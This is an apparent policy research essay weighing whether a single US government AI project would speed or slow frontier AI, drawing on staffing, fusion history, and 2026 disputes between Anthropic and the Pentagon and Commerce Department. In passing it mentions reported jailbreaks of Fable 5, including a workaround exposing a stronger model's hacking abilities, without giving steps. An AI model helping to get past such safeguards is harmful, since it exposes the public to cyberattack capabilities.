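| Average stock award per OpenAI employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million |
| Packages that Meta offered leading researchers | Tens of millions of dollars |

A national project would not have to put researchers on the federal pay scale. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos, and set their own salaries. The law limits how much of those salaries the government reimburses, with narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills it needs. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects could therefore keep paying high salaries, if Congress tolerated them. Stock awards would be harder to replace because their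 value depends on investors expecting the company to grow.

Money might not be enough anyway. Meta used those packages to hire researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it still hadn't caught up with the leading American laboratories when jhallard wrote in early 2026. Jhallard thinks much of a laboratory's skill lies in how particular people work together. If so, a project that kept existing teams together might lose less of that skill than one that paid people generously but reassigned them.

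### Clearances and foreign-born staff

Anyone who works with top-secret information needs a clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's finances, contacts and past. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of new top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. That is longer than the seven-month lead that jhallard thought American laboratories had over Chinese ones in early 2026. Officials can grant interim clearances sooner, and they would surely process a national AI project's applications first. Even so, some of the team would be unable to read its most important results for months.

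Most clearances also require American citizenship. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Lawfare reports that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of frontier developers' technical staff. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants and that seven were born in China.

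These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many immigrants have become citizens. The companies don't publish how many haven't. The supply of new researchers is also heavily foreign. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates from top American programs. More than half were immigrants, judging by where they went to college, and the immigrants were more likely than the Americans to join leading AI companies.

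In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national, even one of its own employees in the United States, could use its newest models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Researchers whom a project turned away could take their knowledge to a rival. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found 80 contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek who had once had an American affiliation. They were the most accomplished group in the study, and most now live in China. But a sample of people who worked on a Chinese company's models is bound to include many who went to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions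 six years later. Most Chinese researchers evidently want to stay, so a large exodus would probably result from a decision to exclude them.

### How Los Alamos handled it

The Manhattan Project needed secrecy, but it also needed foreign scientists, and it bent its rules to recruit them. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was born in Germany and had been an American citizen for only about two years when the laboratory opened. Britain sent a team that included refugees from Germany and Austria. Security officers objected to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, because of his Communist associations, but General Groves ordered them to clear him.

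Groves wanted to keep each group of scientists ignorant of the others' work. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax this restriction inside Los Alamos, where the scientific staff discussed the whole problem at a weekly colloquium. The Army had also planned to make the scientists officers. Several refused to come on those terms, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

So a government can run a secret project without driving away foreign-born scientists, if it puts the result ahead of its usual procedures. It could do so again fairly easily, because the citizenship rule for clearances comes from a 1995 executive order, which a president could change without Congress.

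Staffing a government AI project would be politically harder than staffing Los Alamos was in 1943. Many of the refugees at Los Alamos had fled the government they were working to defeat, whereas many AI researchers come from the country that an American project would be racing, and some have family there. Los Alamos's openness to foreign scientists also let in Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team and gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design. But the British team also did useful work, and excluding foreigners would not have kept out Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York who also passed secrets from Los Alamos.

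### Relocation and incompatible systems

Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to move to a secure site. Scientists did move to Los Alamos, but that was during a war, and most of the staff were young. The Interior Department had less success in peacetime when it moved the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management from Washington to Colorado and other western states, beginning in 2019. Only 41 of the 328 affected employees went, and the rest retired or found other jobs.

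AI researchers have better job options elsewhere than most civil servants, though they might care more about the project. A government could keep more of them by securing the offices they already use instead of moving them, but protecting those offices properly would take longer.

The researchers would then have to work on each other's systems. Jhallard points out that any laboratory can use another's chips, but a better training method may depend on how its inventor built the rest of the model. Some developers have favored "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word, while others have favored "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of them. An improvement to one kind may not help the other at all.

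Suppose a project merges five equal companies and adopts the software of one. Four-fifths of the engineers would have to learn an unfamiliar system. If they worked at half speed for three months, the project would lose 1.2 months of its engineers' output (0.8 × 0.5 × 3). That is a modest loss, and the companies already cope with some variety in their systems. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists three agreements that give Anthropic three different families of chips. Choosing whose system to keep could do more harm than the retraining, because four-fifths of the staff would take the choice to mean that their side had lost.

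### Private investment

Investors would start to leave before most researchers did. Developers have signed contracts for computing power on the assumption that they can keep raising money, and Anthropic's three agreements total about $145 billion. Jhallard expects a public fight with the government to lower a developer's valuation, which would make it harder to raise money and put those contracts in doubt. The government would then have to guarantee the contracts to prevent a wider crash, and in return it would demand board seats, reports and classified work. It would then be paying for compute that investors would otherwise have bought.

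A federal program on the scale of Apollo would add about 18 percent to what the four largest American data center builders plan to spend in 2026. If fear of a takeover led those companies to cut their planned spending by the same percentage, the cuts would cancel out the whole program.

Restrictions on sales could have the same effect without any change of ownership. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that each week of delay uses up some of the short time a developer has to earn back a model's cost. He adds that companies are building data centers for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a short list of approved customers.

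How much investment a takeover would scare off depends on when it happens. If the government acted only after investors had given up on the companies, as Schneier and Sanders propose, there would be little investment left to lose.

### The argument from fusion

When Davidson and Hadshar posted their note on a single Western AGI project to the forum LessWrong, several readers argued about whether merging rival efforts slows a technology down. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would "massively slow down capabilities progress". Someone asked whether it had slowed the American nuclear program. The reply was that fusion power is a relevant case but the Manhattan Project isn't, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

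In Wentworth's account, researchers working on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, tried many designs in the 1960s and were learning fast. Then one group came to dominate. It had charts showing that the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, performed better as it got larger, and it asked for one very large machine instead of many small ones. The group won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. A better and smaller design may exist, but nobody has had the money to find it.

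Supporters of a national AI project make almost the same case. They cite charts showing how models improve with compute, and they want to put the country's chips into one enormous training run.

Another commenter replied that fusion wasn't possible in the 1960s because it needed better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that these advances set off the current boom in fusion companies. On this view, fusion became centralized because it was hard. Someone responded that the advances came at different times over several decades, so they can't explain why so many companies appeared at once. By that person's rough count, about half of the companies don't use tokamaks, and many of those have returned to designs from the 1960s.

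The history supports parts of both arguments. Tokamaks first became the preferred design because they performed better. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported far better results with them than anyone else had achieved, and a British team confirmed those results the next year with its own instruments. Princeton soon converted its main machine, which used a rival design, into a tokamak. Physicists measure progress by the "triple product", which multiplies a plasma's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. By common estimates, the best triple product rose about ten-thousandfold in the three decades after the tokamak's success, so the field made very fast progress while concentrating on one design.

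Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* finds little improvement in the triple product since 2000. During the earlier decades of fast progress, the United States, Europe and Japan each had their own large tokamak. Governments then put much of their hope and money into ITER, a giant tokamak that 35 nations are building together in France. Inference attributes ITER's cost and painfully slow construction to its size and complicated organization. Its managers now expect to start research in 2034.

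A shortage of money may have caused both fusion's slow progress and its narrow choice of designs. American spending on fusion grew after the oil shock of 1973, fell from the mid-1980s, and dropped by about a third in 1996 alone. The cuts hit designs other than the tokamak hard. In 1986 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory finished a $372 million machine of another design, and the Energy Department shut it down before it ran any fusion experiments.

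Better materials also mattered. Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told Congress that a successful test of a new superconducting magnet helped his company raise $1.8 billion (Mumgaard (2025)). Stronger magnets let a much smaller tokamak do the work of a huge one, so private investors could afford to build it. This shows that tokamaks needed better magnets, but not what the abandoned designs would have achieved with the same money.

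The public programs were of some use to the companies that followed them. Ford (2024) warns in *A Public Path to Building a Star on Earth* that moving support from national laboratories to private efforts would be premature, because many of the new designs are unproven.

Fusion is better evidence against building a single machine by committee than against concentrating on a single design. The comparison is also too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because a training run takes months and ITER has taken decades, so an AI project that chose badly could try something else much sooner. Its leaders would still need to notice the mistake, which is easier when a rival has done better.

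### One management or the best of several

A laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, which experiments to run, how to fix a failing training run and when to rewrite bad code, so two teams with the same chips can progress at very different rates. When several companies compete, the frontier advances as fast as the best-run one, while a single project is more likely to advance at an ordinary pace.

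Suppose five companies have equal resources, and good or bad management typically makes a company 20 percent faster or slower than average. If their speeds follow a bell curve, the fastest of the five will on average be about 23 percent faster than the mean. A merged project with average management would fall behind that company by a little over two months a year. After about two and a half years, this lag would cancel out the five or six months that pooled compute might save.

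A government could put the best company's managers in charge, but it would have to know which company was best. Officials can see test scores, audits and how readily a company accepts their terms. Jhallard doubts they can tell how quickly a company turns an idea into a working model, or which company will be ahead in six months.

They would also have to choose between technical approaches. When the Manhattan Project proposal appeared in November 2024, OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more compute on each question. That approach needs different data centers from ever larger training runs, and Hyperdimensional asked whether the Defense Department would choose correctly between the two. The companies didn't have to agree on an answer. jhallard thinks OpenAI's early bet on reasoning was still helping its mathematics and science results in 2026.

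Davidson and Hadshar note that teams could still race each other inside one project, and the Manhattan Project paid for five routes to a bomb at once. But those teams would depend on the same leaders for their chips. Senior OpenAI employees left to start a rival, Anthropic, because they disagreed with their managers. Under a single national project, people in that position could still leave, but they might be unable to get enough compute to show they were right.

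### When AI does the research

Most of these disruptions would occur because frontier developers depend on people who are hard to replace, and the companies are trying to end that dependence. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's production code now goes through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024.

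Neither company has automated half its research. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that staff chose to give to agents, and the agents' success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Producing more code also doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. Deciding what to work on takes judgment, which jhallard thinks may be the hardest part of the job to automate.

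Even partial automation would change how much a takeover would disrupt research. Suppose research output equals staff raised to the power *a*, multiplied by compute raised to the power 1 − *a*. The larger *a* is, the more the work depends on people. Suppose also that a takeover leaves a project with two-thirds as many usable researchers as the largest developer had, but 3.5 times the compute.

| Dependence on staff (*a*) | Effect of losing staff | Effect of more compute | Output compared with before |
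|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.72 | × 1.28 | × 0.93 |
| 0.5 | × 0.82 | × 1.87 | × 1.53 |
| 0.2 | × 0.92 | × 2.72 | × 2.51 |

The formula is a simplification and nobody knows the value of *a*. It also leaves out the months a project would spend reorganizing. But it shows why the same takeover could slow research when people do most of the work and speed it up when AI does.

Automation could also make know-how easier to seize. An agent that runs an experiment usually leaves a record of what it tried, and a model trained on a company's code and past experiments may pick up some of what its staff know. A project that took over the computers would get the records and the model. It would also need fewer staff, so it would need fewer security clearances and could afford to pay the remaining staff very well.

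Those who remained would each have more bargaining power, at least for a while. Jhallard suggests that the last 50 people in a laboratory might be impossible to replace. But a developer that came to depend on 15 executives and largely automated research would look much more like an ordinary defense contractor. Officials know how to pressure executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability.

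A patient government might therefore wait until the companies needed fewer people, which jhallard considers perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run. But if automation had doubled the pace of research by then, a six-month interruption would lose as much progress as a year's interruption does now.

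## What has happened where governments have already intervened in frontier AI?

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use its models, and a few months later the Commerce Department forced the company to take its newest models off the market for 18 days. China has pressed its developers to train on domestic chips. Neither government merged rival developers or gave one program most of the country's compute, so these cases are better evidence about the delays government control causes than about the gains from pooling resources. Developers also keep some of their plans secret, and nobody can observe what they would have released without government intervention.

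### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed over what the military could do with Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

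On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

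The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Act, so courts had no reason to decide whether officials can make a developer retrain a model, the order jhallard imagined.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation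 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The dispute is unresolved. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, and it was still waiting for an answer on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

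Anthropic's valuation rose during the fight, although jhallard expected such disputes to lower it. Investors valued the company at $380 billion two weeks before the designation, and Fortune later put its value at nearly $1 trillion. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of the year, when the fight began. Anthropic released Fable 5 while its lawsuits were pending and sold shares to the public on November 19 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

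Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. Its prospectus warns that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also mentions the Pentagon in its list of dangers. But lawyers put almost every plausible danger into a prospectus, so the warnings are weak evidence of actual damage.

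The company could also afford to lose this customer. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that spring. The Pentagon didn't interfere with the company's chips, staff or research plans. An order to retrain Claude would have, and it might have driven away the researchers who cared most about the limits. The case shows that a rich developer can survive losing a government contract, but a takeover would be much harder to survive.

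*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes some disagreement within the Trump administration over Anthropic. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to restate that the blacklist stood after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had by then made its own security agreement with the company. A single national project would need those departments to agree, or someone with the authority to overrule one of them.

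### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two new models. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

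The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, even though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic and the administration described the danger differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reason. It understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It had seen a narrow one, in which a user asks the model to read code and fix its flaws, and it said other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says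 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

Those claims about how serious the problem was can't both be right, and each side had a reason to slant its account. The government lifted the controls fairly quickly. In late June it let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). It withdrew the rest of the order on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

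This is the clearest measured delay in any of the American cases, and it was a delay in availability. If a model has six months before a better one replaces it, 18 days off the market is a tenth of its useful life, and the company could lose a lot of revenue.

The effect on research was probably much smaller. Suppose 40 percent of a laboratory's researchers are foreign nationals, and going back to an older model makes them 20 percent less productive. Over 18 days, the laboratory would lose about a day and a half of work (0.4 × 0.2 × 18). Under the same assumptions, a permanent ban would cut its output by 8 percent, and by more as researchers came to depend on the newest models.

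The effect of a government delay also depends on whether it comes before training or before release. If a company releases four models a year and officials hold each finished one for 18 days, the public gets every model 18 days late, but the company can train the next one in the meantime. If the company instead had to wait 18 days for approval before training each new model, the delays would add up to 72 days a year. A licensing rule for large training runs could therefore slow AI much more than a release rule with the same waiting time.

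Anthropic warned that if officials applied the standard behind the order to every frontier developer, new model releases would essentially stop. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound, though limited. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so an order triggered by any narrow jailbreak could apply to any model. Officials did not apply the standard that broadly in June.

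The next such order might be less disruptive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that determine their users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. It would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign staff would lose access to the model.

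### Testing before release

Anthropic says that in the weeks before it launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The company then launched based on those tests, and does not mention waiting for official permission.

Such testing has been voluntary from the start. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers had limited time with each model because the companies set the launch dates.

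Outside testers probably delayed Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 by no more than a few weeks, and may not have delayed it at all, because companies test their models anyway and several groups can work at the same time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a stronger case of delay. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model's first rollout to vetted partners. It is unclear how much of the delay the government caused, because OpenAI might have started with a small group of customers anyway, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos in April.

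Testing Fable 5 before launch did not prevent the later order. Developers might accept a slower review more willingly if passing it gave them some protection from a sudden recall. Anthropic has asked for something like this. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would probably delay every release somewhat and make a shutdown like the one in June less likely.

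### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a state AI project, although the government did not design it to build a frontier model. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the order compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology.

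The order set a series of deadlines:

| Days after the order | Date | What the department had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
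| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The early work went quickly. On December 18, 2025, less than four weeks after the order, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It published a list of 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. That was 20 days after the first deadline but within the additional 30 days the order allowed for White House review.

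An agency can write a list or sign a cooperation agreement without competitive bidding, a new appropriation or a security authorization. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the department could avoid the usual delays in federal computing. The 270-day deadline was more ambitious, but the department could meet it with one demonstration on computers it already owned. The order also required the department only to "seek" to do this, and only if money was available.

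In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission's AI work, a tiny fraction of private spending. Genesis may be very useful to scientists, and it could help AI developers indirectly by giving them scientific data and difficult problems. But it gets its best models from the companies, so it can't show whether a government could build better ones itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

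On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

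The force's job is committee work, more like that of Roosevelt's uranium committee than that of the Manhattan Project under Groves. It has 120 days to finish, which makes the deadline February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. As of early December 2026, it is therefore too soon to look for an effect on any model.

A task force with senior members from several parts of the government could still affect the speed of AI development later. During the first half of 2026, AI companies had to deal with conflicting demands, as the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on their models and the Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards. The task force might settle such conflicts and spare companies some delay, but it might also become one more office whose approval they need.

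### China's approval rules and state support

China has directed its AI developers for longer than the United States has, mostly without owning them. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 with a waiting list, and opened it to everyone on August 31, once it had approval. Baidu also needed the time to improve the product, so the rules probably account for only part of the five-and-a-half-month delay.

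That delay did not put Chinese developers permanently behind, since they could keep working on their next models.

The Chinese government also helps AI companies. Local governments give them cheap electricity and vouchers for computing time, and in early 2025 the central government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that doesn't require a job offer. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets.

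Nobody has a good estimate of how much time this support saved. The fund is small by industry standards, and large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their own computers. The vouchers and cheap power probably matter more to smaller companies, which would otherwise have had trouble getting started.

### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

The best-known case of Chinese government direction slowing a model involves DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American developers in January 2025. That August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company after R1's release to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's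 for running the finished model.

DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May 2025, and the newspaper's sources said the chip problems were the main reason it missed that date. They also said data preparation had taken longer than expected. The Information had earlier reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. These explanations are compatible, since a team that spends months fixing failed runs has less time to improve the model. But all of them come from anonymous sources, and DeepSeek never published a schedule to measure the delay against.

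Later releases suggest that the setback was temporary. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. V4 followed in April 2026, with support for Huawei's chips. In January 2026, another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware. It was much smaller than a frontier language model, but it showed that training on domestic chips was becoming practical.

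The pressure to use domestic chips has spread well beyond DeepSeek. In September 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that data centers with state funding had to use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones already installed. Replacing installed chips delays a data center's completion. Some companies kept using Nvidia's chips by training their models in Southeast Asian data centers.

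Beijing's influence is difficult to separate from Washington's. American export controls had already cut Chinese developers off from the best Nvidia chips, so many would have needed to try Huawei's eventually. A policy that delays DeepSeek by a few months in 2025 might also leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2030, because Huawei needs demanding customers to find the faults in its products. An estimate based on one late model would leave out that benefit.

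As of December 2026, China's best models are still only months behind the strongest public American ones, and its developers lead the world in models that anyone can download. State direction has evidently not crippled them. They may have done well partly because Beijing, unlike the Soviet ministries that ran computing, left several companies competing for customers and let DeepSeek go back to Nvidia when the Huawei chips failed.

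## Which effect would be larger, and under what conditions?

A simple formula shows which quantities would decide whether a merger of the leading AI developers sped progress up or slowed it down:

net months gained after T months of operation = g − d − (1 − f)T

Here g is the one-time gain from pooling the companies' resources, d is the progress lost during the transition, and f is the project's later speed as a fraction of the speed private companies would have kept up.

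Suppose g is 12 months, d is 6 months and f is 0.8. When the merged project starts work, it is 6 months ahead of where the companies would have been. It then loses a fifth of a month every month, so its lead is gone after 30 months, and after 60 months it is 6 months behind. In the table, g stays at 12 months while d and f vary.

| Transition delay (d) | f = 0.6 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.9 | f = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
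| 3 months | Falls behind after 22.5 months | After 45 months | After 90 months | Stays ahead |
| 6 months | After 15 months | After 30 months | After 60 months | Stays ahead |
| 9 months | After 7.5 months | After 15 months | After 30 months | Stays ahead |
| 15 months | Always behind | Always behind | Always behind | Catches up after 30 months |

Over one year, the result depends mostly on g and d. With a 6-month head start, a project would still be ahead after a year if it ran at just over half the companies' speed. To still be ahead after ten years, it would have to run at more than 95 percent of their speed.

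### How good are the numbers?

The best evidence is for g. Chip counts support a gain of 9 to 12 months of compute growth, which is about 4.5 to 6 months of overall progress if half of progress comes from better methods. In that case, a project with a 6-month transition would have no head start unless shared secrets added to the gain.

No one has measured d for an AI takeover either. Google took a year to finish moving its model-building teams into one laboratory, and it released the first Gemini models during that year, so work evidently continued. A team that works at half speed for a year loses 6 months, so 6 is a reasonable guess for d in an easy merger, though it may be too low for a hostile one.

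An f of 0.8 is close to the result of the last comparison of average and excellent management, but that comparison relies on an assumption about how much companies differ. An estimate based on chip production is slightly firmer. A project that already held nearly all the world's AI chips would be limited by chip production to tripling its compute each year, which is 79 percent as fast as OpenAI's recent fourfold annual growth (log 3 ÷ log 4). If compute drives half of progress, f would be about 0.9 before counting any delay from bureaucracy.

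A project could have an f above 1 if the government kept adding money that investors would not have provided, or if research came to depend much more on compute than on people. Its f could also rise above 1 without the project getting any faster, if private progress slowed. For example, if investors abandoned the companies and private progress halved, a project running at 0.8 of the old private speed would have an f of 1.6. The companies' proposed slowdown, if carried out, would have a similar effect. A lasting speedup is most believable if something goes wrong in the private sector first.

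### What the fast projects had in common

The table compares the historical cases on five conditions that affect whether state control speeds up a technology, and adds frontier AI for comparison.

| Case | Settled science | Target | Short of money before the state paid | Exempt from normal rules | Existing private effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Fixed | Yes | Yes | No | Fast |
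| Apollo | Yes | Fixed | Yes | Partly | No | Fast |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, with a design to copy | Fixed | Yes | Yes | No | Fast |
| Soviet general-purpose computing | Yes | Moving | Yes, and it stayed short | No | No | Fell behind |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | No | Vague | Yes | Partly | Small | Missed its goals |
| Operation Warp Speed | Mostly | Fixed | For some companies | Yes | Yes | Fast |
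| JEDI cloud contract | Yes | Moving | No | No | Yes | Canceled |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Partly | Moving | No | Not without new law | Very large | Unknown |

Seven famous cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But every fast project had a fixed target and at least some freedom from normal rules. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a partial exception on targets, because the project kept up with a changing technology, though for a single customer that could test the result. Warp Speed is the only fast project where strong companies were already at work, and it left them separate.

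A government would usually add most where money is short and there is little private effort, and these are the conditions that frontier AI meets least well. Levin and Maas roughly defined a Manhattan Project for AGI as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond the private sector's means. Ten times OpenAI's expected spending on compute in 2026 would be $500 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of American GDP, nearly four times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Merging the five leading developers would give the project only about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, well short of the tenfold minimum in that definition.

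It is harder to tell whether the state of the science favors one large project. Developers know that more compute and better training produce more capable models, so a large project would have plenty of work to do. But Levin and Maas also considered the possibility that AGI depends on one final discovery that takes few resources to use once somebody has made it. In that case, extra chips would help little, and several independent teams would be more likely than one to make the discovery.

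Frontier AI could still be exempted from normal rules. A war or a frightening incident might persuade Congress to provide several years of money and limit lawsuits. That would raise f and probably lower d, but would not give the project a fixed target.

### Three forms of control

Lighter forms of control lose most of the gain from pooling but also avoid most of the transition. The values below are guesses, chosen to show how the forms differ.

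| Form of control | g | d | f | Net after one year | Net after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with infrastructure | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.6 months ahead | 1.8 months ahead |
| Direction of private companies | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.6 months behind | 2.8 months behind |
| Single national project, high gain | 12 | 6 | 0.8 | 3.6 months ahead | 1.2 months behind |
| Single national project, lower gain | 6 | 6 | 0.8 | 2.4 months behind | 7.2 months behind |

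Help with infrastructure means faster grid connections, federal land, permits, and loans for factories that make scarce equipment. If compute drives half of progress, this help would have to raise the yearly growth of a developer's compute from fourfold to about 4.6-fold for f to reach 1.05. That is a large increase to expect from such measures, and most of the benefit would arrive only after new plants and power lines were finished. Still, this is the least risky form of government involvement, because researchers stay with their employers and investors keep their shares.

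Direction of private companies is the form of government control most likely to produce a pure slowdown, because the companies would face all of a national project's later friction without getting its pooled chips. An f of 0.95 equals about 18 days of waiting a year. If officials instead made each developer wait 18 days before each of four training runs a year, f would be about 0.8, and after three years the companies would be more than 8 months behind where they would otherwise have been. Progress could be faster if officials used their authority mainly to get developers scarce supplies, or if they reviewed finished models while the companies trained the next ones.

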